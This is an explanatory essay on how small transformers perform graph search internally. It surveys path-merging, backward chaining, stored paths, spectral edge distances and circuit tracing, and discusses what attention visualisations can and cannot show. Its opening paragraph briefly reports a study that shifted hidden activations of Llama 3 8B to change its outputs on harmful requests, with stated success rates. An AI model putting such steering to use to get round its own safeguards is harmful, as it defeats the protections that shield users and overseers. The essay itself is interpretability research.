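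The test should also record the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues shifted hidden vectors in fine-tuned models just far enough to cross a boundary learned by a linear classifier, then had GPT-4o judge whether the output had changed as intended. For Llama 3 8B on a set of harmful requests, the success rate was 50% when they changed written reasoning, but only 5% for continuous thoughts.

Adding a node is a poor test of the graph model's answer, because the hand-built search then reaches both candidates and predicts a tie. Replacing thought 1 with the embedding of p2 gives a clearer result. The model should then answer n if the thoughts carry the search, or t if it gets the answer from the prompt, where r is still the root. Zhu and colleagues' test set has 419 questions, so a model that chose between the two at random would pick n between about 45% and 55% of the time in 95% of such tests.

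## Graph search inside the layers of models without continuous thoughts

GPT-2 can answer ProsQA questions without its continuous thoughts, so if it searches the graph, the search must take place inside its twelve layers. A display of that search would have one panel per layer instead of one per thought. Each panel would have to show many vectors, because every position in the prompt has a hidden state at every layer, and any of them could hold part of the search. Most of the evidence about search within layers comes from small transformers that researchers trained only on graphs and whose internals they then examined.

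### Path-merging

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to name the next node on a path from a root to a goal. The prompt gives the root, the goal and the edges of a directed graph without cycles, in which the goal is reachable from the root. Their main model has six layers with one attention head each and handles graphs of up to 41 nodes. Every position can attend to both earlier and later positions, unlike in GPT-2.

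They proposed that the model runs an algorithm they call path-merging. Each node's vector stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, at first only the node itself. In every layer, attention finds a node at the edge of this set and copies in the set stored there. All nodes do this at the same time. On the chain A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H, the set stored at A grows like this:

| After layer | A copies from | Set stored at A | Breadth-first search from A after as many steps |
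|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | A | A |
| 1 | B, which holds B | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | B, which holds B and C | A to C | A to C |
| 3 | C, which holds C to E | A to E | A to D |
| 4 | E, which holds E to H | A to H | A to E |

From layer 2, the distance covered doubles with each layer, because the node that A copies from has also been extending its own set. Path-merging connects A to H in four layers, while breadth-first search takes seven steps. A head could also attend to a node one edge beyond the set, in which case the set at A would grow to two, four and then eight nodes, and the search would finish after three layers.

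The table also shows that a picture could easily confuse the two algorithms. Both give the same result for A for the first two layers, so a graph with short paths can't separate them. They differ more clearly at the other nodes. After layer 2, E already stores E, F and G, although no search from A has got that far. A display of only the root's vector would leave this out.

### Rebuilding the operations for one graph

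Saparov and colleagues did not read the algorithm off the attention weights. For each input, they rebuilt the network of attention operations that the answer depended on:

1. **Run the model** on one graph and save its attention weights, hidden states and output.
2. **Test the last layer.** Set each attention weight of the final position to zero in turn. If the logit of the model's answer falls by more than 0.4, the operation is important. Then raise each weight to the largest value in its row, rescale the row and apply the same test.
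3. **Test the earlier layers** in the same way. An operation there is important if changing it lowers the answer's logit by more than 0.4, or shifts the logarithm of an important last-layer weight by more than √d/20, where d is the width of the model.
4. **Find what each important operation depends on.** Replace one node with a node that isn't in the graph, or blank out the encoding of one position, and recompute the match between query and key. If it changes by more than √d/10, the operation uses that piece of information.
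5. **Link the operations.** At the start, each position holds only its own token and its place in the prompt. An operation is explained if the positions it connects already hold everything it depends on, and the receiving position then holds all of that information too. Discard any operation that doesn't lead to the answer.

The second half of step 2 matters for anyone who colours edges by attention, because in some layers a position attended strongly to every token except one, and the information came from that one token. An attention map would have shown the edge that carried the information as the weakest.

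Saparov and colleagues then kept only two kinds of operation: merges of two sets, and copies from nodes that can be reached from the root or the goal. They counted an input as explained by path-merging if, for every node on the path from root to goal, an unbroken series of merges led from the node's token in the first layer to the final position in the last layer.

This takes far more computing than an attention map, which needs only one run of the model. The number of runs is the number of layers, times the square of the prompt length, times the number of pieces of information changed. With six layers and a 128-token prompt, one graph takes 98,304 runs for each piece of information changed.

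### How many inputs path-merging explains

The difficulty of a graph depends on its lookahead, the number of edges the model must search before it can tell the right branch from the others. Randomly generated graphs nearly always have a lookahead of one or two. Saparov and colleagues therefore also built a balanced training set, in which lookaheads up to 20 are equally common and extra nodes remove the obvious shortcuts. They tested 100 new graphs at each lookahead:

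| Trained on | Lookahead 2 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced graphs, lookahead up to 20 | 94% | 98% | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| Balanced graphs, lookahead up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 99% | 95% | 84% |
| Random graphs | 100% | 87% | 59% | 43% | 67% |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model in the top row answered nearly every question correctly, and path-merging explains at least 92% of its inputs at every lookahead. The bottom row is a useful control because it shows that the method doesn't always find path-merging.

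But the method traces how the model arrived at whatever it answered, and a chain of merges can evidently be present when the answer is wrong. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 still coped with 13 and 14. It failed beyond that, yet path-merging explains 84% to 95% of its inputs at lookaheads from 15 to 19. The model trained on random graphs already had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, where path-merging explains 88% of its inputs.

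The high figures at short lookaheads are also weaker evidence than they look, because a search that adds one edge per layer also merges sets, one of which is always small. Saparov and colleagues found that between 69% and 86% of merges in the top-row model combined the largest sets available. The figures at long lookaheads are more convincing, because six layers that each added one edge could not cover a lookahead of 19.

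The models often failed to learn the task on larger graphs. When eight-layer models were trained from 14 random starting points for each graph size, the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size rose towards 50 nodes. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, increasing the model from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters did not make it find the solution sooner. In 2024, Saparov and colleagues took this as a sign that scale alone would not produce robust search. They were extrapolating from very small models trained in one way. The reconstruction also did not cover the models that failed on larger graphs.

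In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer one reason for such failures. They proved that on undirected graphs, where edges can be followed both ways, a simplified transformer with L layers can connect nodes up to 3^L edges apart, but no further. The distance triples with each layer because a node can attend to any node whose set of reachable nodes overlaps with its own, and copy that set. If both sets extend one edge, the two nodes are up to two edges apart, and the copied set adds a third. Two layers would be enough for the eight-node chain. This method relies on undirected edges, because in a directed graph two nodes can lead to a third without either leading to the other.

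A two-layer model trained on random 20-node graphs got nearly all new random graphs completely right. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, it scored close to zero, although no two connected nodes were more than nine steps apart. The model had learned to call two nodes connected if both have many edges. Ye and colleagues showed that training graphs with distances beyond the model's limit encourage this shortcut, while graphs within the limit encourage the real algorithm. The shortcut and the algorithm both give the right answer on a typical random graph, so a visualisation based on such graphs could show a search that the model doesn't perform.

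### Searching backwards from the goal

A model may also search backwards from the goal. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model to write out the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to one of its leaves. The model wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Searching backwards makes sense in a tree because a node may have two children but has only one parent.

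The first layer copies the source of each edge to the position of its target, much as in the two-layer breadth-first construction, and copies the goal to the final position. In every later layer, the attention head finds the edge that leads into the current node and copies that edge's source. The search climbs one edge per layer after the first, so six layers allow five edges. On the eight-node chain, the final position would collect H, G, F, E, D and C, and the search would stop before reaching B, the node the model has to name.

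In such cases, the model uses other positions as working memory. At positions whose own content is no longer needed, such as commas, it traces paths upward from other nodes at the same time, and the last layers join these partial paths. As a fallback, the model favours children of the current node that aren't leaves.

Brinkmann and colleagues drew this as a grid of tokens and layers. They selected three positions and coloured each token according to which of the three attended to it most. The picture shows three climbs, each from a different starting point. They then tested this account by intervening on the model. If layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. Swapping these outputs preserved nearly all of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges. Replacing the contents of the memory positions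 had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little at five and a clear effect on longer ones, as expected if the model uses those positions only when the main climb does not reach far enough. They examined only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the model was trained on shuffled lists.

Later work found the same backward search in star graphs, where several chains leave a central node. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that small models trained to predict two tokens ahead work back from the end node, and that attention in an eight-layer model looks much the same. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) shows the final token's attention in each layer beside the graph. In models that solved the task, early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes nearer the source, while models that failed showed no structured pattern.

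### Paths stored in the weights

All of these models read the graph from the prompt. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, used one fixed graph for the whole of training, with 100 to 500 nodes. The prompt names only a source and a target, and the model has to write a path between them from memory. In a simplified one-layer version, the score of each possible next node k is a sum of two stored numbers:

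score of k = M(current node, k) + V(target, k).

M is large if training included an edge from the current node to k. V is large if a training path to the same target passed through k after its first node. The best next node has high values for both. Attention is needed only to look up the target, and in trained one-layer models nearly all of it went to the target token at every step.

An attention display of the ALPINE model would be empty, because the prompt contains no edges to colour and the attention stays on the same token throughout the path. *The Depth Ceiling* takes the lack of structured attention as confirmation that the failed models had no strategy. The ALPINE model is a reason for caution about that inference, since it has a strategy even though its attention never moves.

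The stored numbers work less well when two nodes can only be connected by joining pieces of several training paths. Suppose the training paths are A→B→C→D and C→D→E→F, and the question asks for a path from A to F. The model has stored the edge A→B, but V(F, B) is low because no training path to F went through B. V(F, D) and V(F, E) are high because D and E lie on a training path to F, but neither directly follows A. No node scores highly both as a next step from A and as a step towards F. Wang and colleagues found much lower accuracy for such pairs, even in models with six layers and six heads.

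### Distances between edges

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the graph display described in earlier sections. They trained two-layer models to write out shortest paths in undirected graphs of three to ten nodes. They then drew the second layer's attention on the graph, with thicker lines for more attention and one panel for each node the model wrote. One head attends to the edges at the current node and another to the edges at the target.

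The picture suggests a search that starts from both ends and meets in the middle. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence of a traditional step-by-step method. They concluded that the first layer gives each edge coordinates, which are similar for edges a short walk apart. The second layer then picks the edge at the current node whose coordinates are closest to those of an edge at the target.

The coordinates resemble those from spectral decomposition, a standard technique. It starts from the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. The eigenvectors of the line graph's Laplacian matrix vary gradually from neighbour to neighbour, and their entries serve as coordinates. In the simplest version, the seven edges of the eight-node chain get the values 0.97, 0.78, 0.43, 0, −0.43, −0.78 and −0.97. A model at B compares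 A–B (0.97) and B–C (0.78) with the target's edge G–H (−0.97). B–C is closer, so the model moves to C. It chooses this step without tracing the nodes in between, and the comparison takes one layer however far away the target is.

Distances between edges in the model had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the spectral version. Cohen and colleagues also wrote the method as an ordinary program, which found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, against 99.42% for the model. The similar scores are weak evidence that the model uses this method, because any correct shortest-path program would also agree with a model that is nearly always right. Comparing the mistakes would be more informative. A prediction about vector size provides better evidence. A ten-node graph can have 45 edges, so the vectors should need at least 45 numbers. Models with a width of 64 learned the task, but models with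 a width of 32 learned it only when the graphs had no more than 25 edges.

### Tracing features instead of attention

Attention maps leave out the feed-forward networks, which circuit tracing is meant to include. For each layer, researchers train a substitute for the feed-forward network. This substitute, called a transcoder, has only a few features active at a time. Researchers then draw the active features as nodes and join them with lines whose thickness shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the answer.

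In September 2025, Dai, Lo and colleagues applied circuit tracing to five-layer models in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*. In their main example, the model must go from node 4 to node 7 through node 5. The trace shows the model combining the edges 4–5 and 5–7 before it outputs node 5, which they call token merging. This merging took place mostly in the first two layers for sparser graphs, and more often in the third for denser graphs.

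They also found that the models' answers relied partly on memorised edges. The training graphs were pieces of one larger graph, and a model given a single node could output that node's neighbours. When the larger graph had ten nodes, models learned all of it before they learned to use only the edges listed in the prompt. A trace can therefore mix edges from the prompt with memorised ones, and the drawing needs to distinguish the two.

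A month later, the same group expanded the method in *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025), which traces each token of a written answer back to the tokens it depended on, joins these traces into one graph per answer, and then combines the graphs of many answers. They applied it to language models with up to eight billion parameters on mathematics, logic and science questions. Tracing one answer took between half an hour and three hours. Transcoders only approximate the networks they replace, so these traces can miss real connections or include spurious ones.

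Token merging is too broad a description to identify an algorithm, because path-merging, backward chaining and the spectral method would all bring the edges 4–5 and 5–7 together. The path in the example has only two edges, too few for path-merging to be faster than breadth-first search. The same trace on a path of seven edges could distinguish these algorithms by showing which nodes each layer had joined.

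### Depth-first search in written steps

Even when a model writes out its search, its attention patterns can be misleading about how it chooses each step. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from written traces. The first layer copies information from the preceding token so that the second layer can read edges and past moves. The second layer has two heads. The forward head raises the score of every child of the current node and lowers the score of every node already in the trace. The backtracking head adds a smaller amount to the score of the node from which the search first reached the current node.

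For example, in a graph with the edges r→a, r→b and a→c, a new child scores 2 points and going back scores 1. From r the model may move to a, and from a to c. Since c has no children, the model goes back to a, which scores 1. At a, the edge to c adds 2 points, but these are subtracted because c is already in the trace. The model therefore returns to r, where b still scores 2.

On the second visit to a, the forward head still attends to the edge a→c. A display that coloured only edges would show a→c brightly but would not show why the model turns back, because that depends on the attention to earlier steps of the trace.

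Ma and Sojoudi trained only the matrices that determine attention in the second layer and fixed everything else in advance. They used a single graph shape with shuffled labels as training data. They proved that this training drives the error towards zero on every graph with the same number of nodes. In experiments with 16 nodes, the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions. In 2024, Saparov and colleagues found that small models struggled to learn depth-first search as graphs grew, even when they could write their steps down. The two results are compatible, since those models had to learn every layer from scratch.

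The paper also shows that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can check whether a branch leads to the goal within 1 + 2^(k−3) edges before committing to that branch. This range is two edges with three layers and nine with six. The 2^(k−3) term doubles with each added layer because the transformer merges sets of reachable nodes, as in path-merging. This result is a construction, and the training result covers only the two-layer model.

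### Which algorithms a picture can tell apart

Each of these algorithms would light up the eight-node chain differently if a model used it to get from A to H:

| Algorithm | What a panel-by-panel display would show | Steps needed to connect A and H |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | B, C, D and so on, one node per panel | 7 |
| Path-merging | sets growing at all nodes at once, with A reaching B, C, E and H | 4 layers |
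| Backward chaining | H, G, F and so on, one node per panel | 8 layers, without memory positions |
| Stored paths | attention on the target in every panel | 1 layer |
| Spectral distances | the edges at the current node and at H | 2 layers |

If the reference row showed breadth-first search, every other algorithm would look like a failure. Path-merging would seem to skip D, and backward chaining would shade nodes that the root has not reached. Averages could instead hide the difference between algorithms. In a tree, backward chaining selects exactly the nodes on the solution path, so a table of averages would show a strong preference for optimal nodes and might be mistaken for a breadth-first search that favours the correct branch.

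Only the last stage of rebuilding the operations assumes a particular algorithm. The tests for importance don't assume one, but the sorting keeps only merges and copies from nodes linked to the root or the goal, so the result would omit a different method running alongside. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their models might use other algorithms or shortcuts on some inputs. Running the reconstruction on a model known to do something else, such as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree climber, would show whether it can distinguish climbing one edge from merging large sets. A model with random weights is too easy a control to test that distinction.

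Applying part of the method to the two-layer model with continuous thoughts would take little compute. An average ProsQA prompt has 114 tokens and the second layer has eight heads, so the first thought depends on 912 attention weights in that layer. Setting each weight to zero in turn would take 912 runs of a small model. Colouring every edge by the resulting drop in the answer's logit would show which edges the answer depends on, whether or not the model attends to them strongly.
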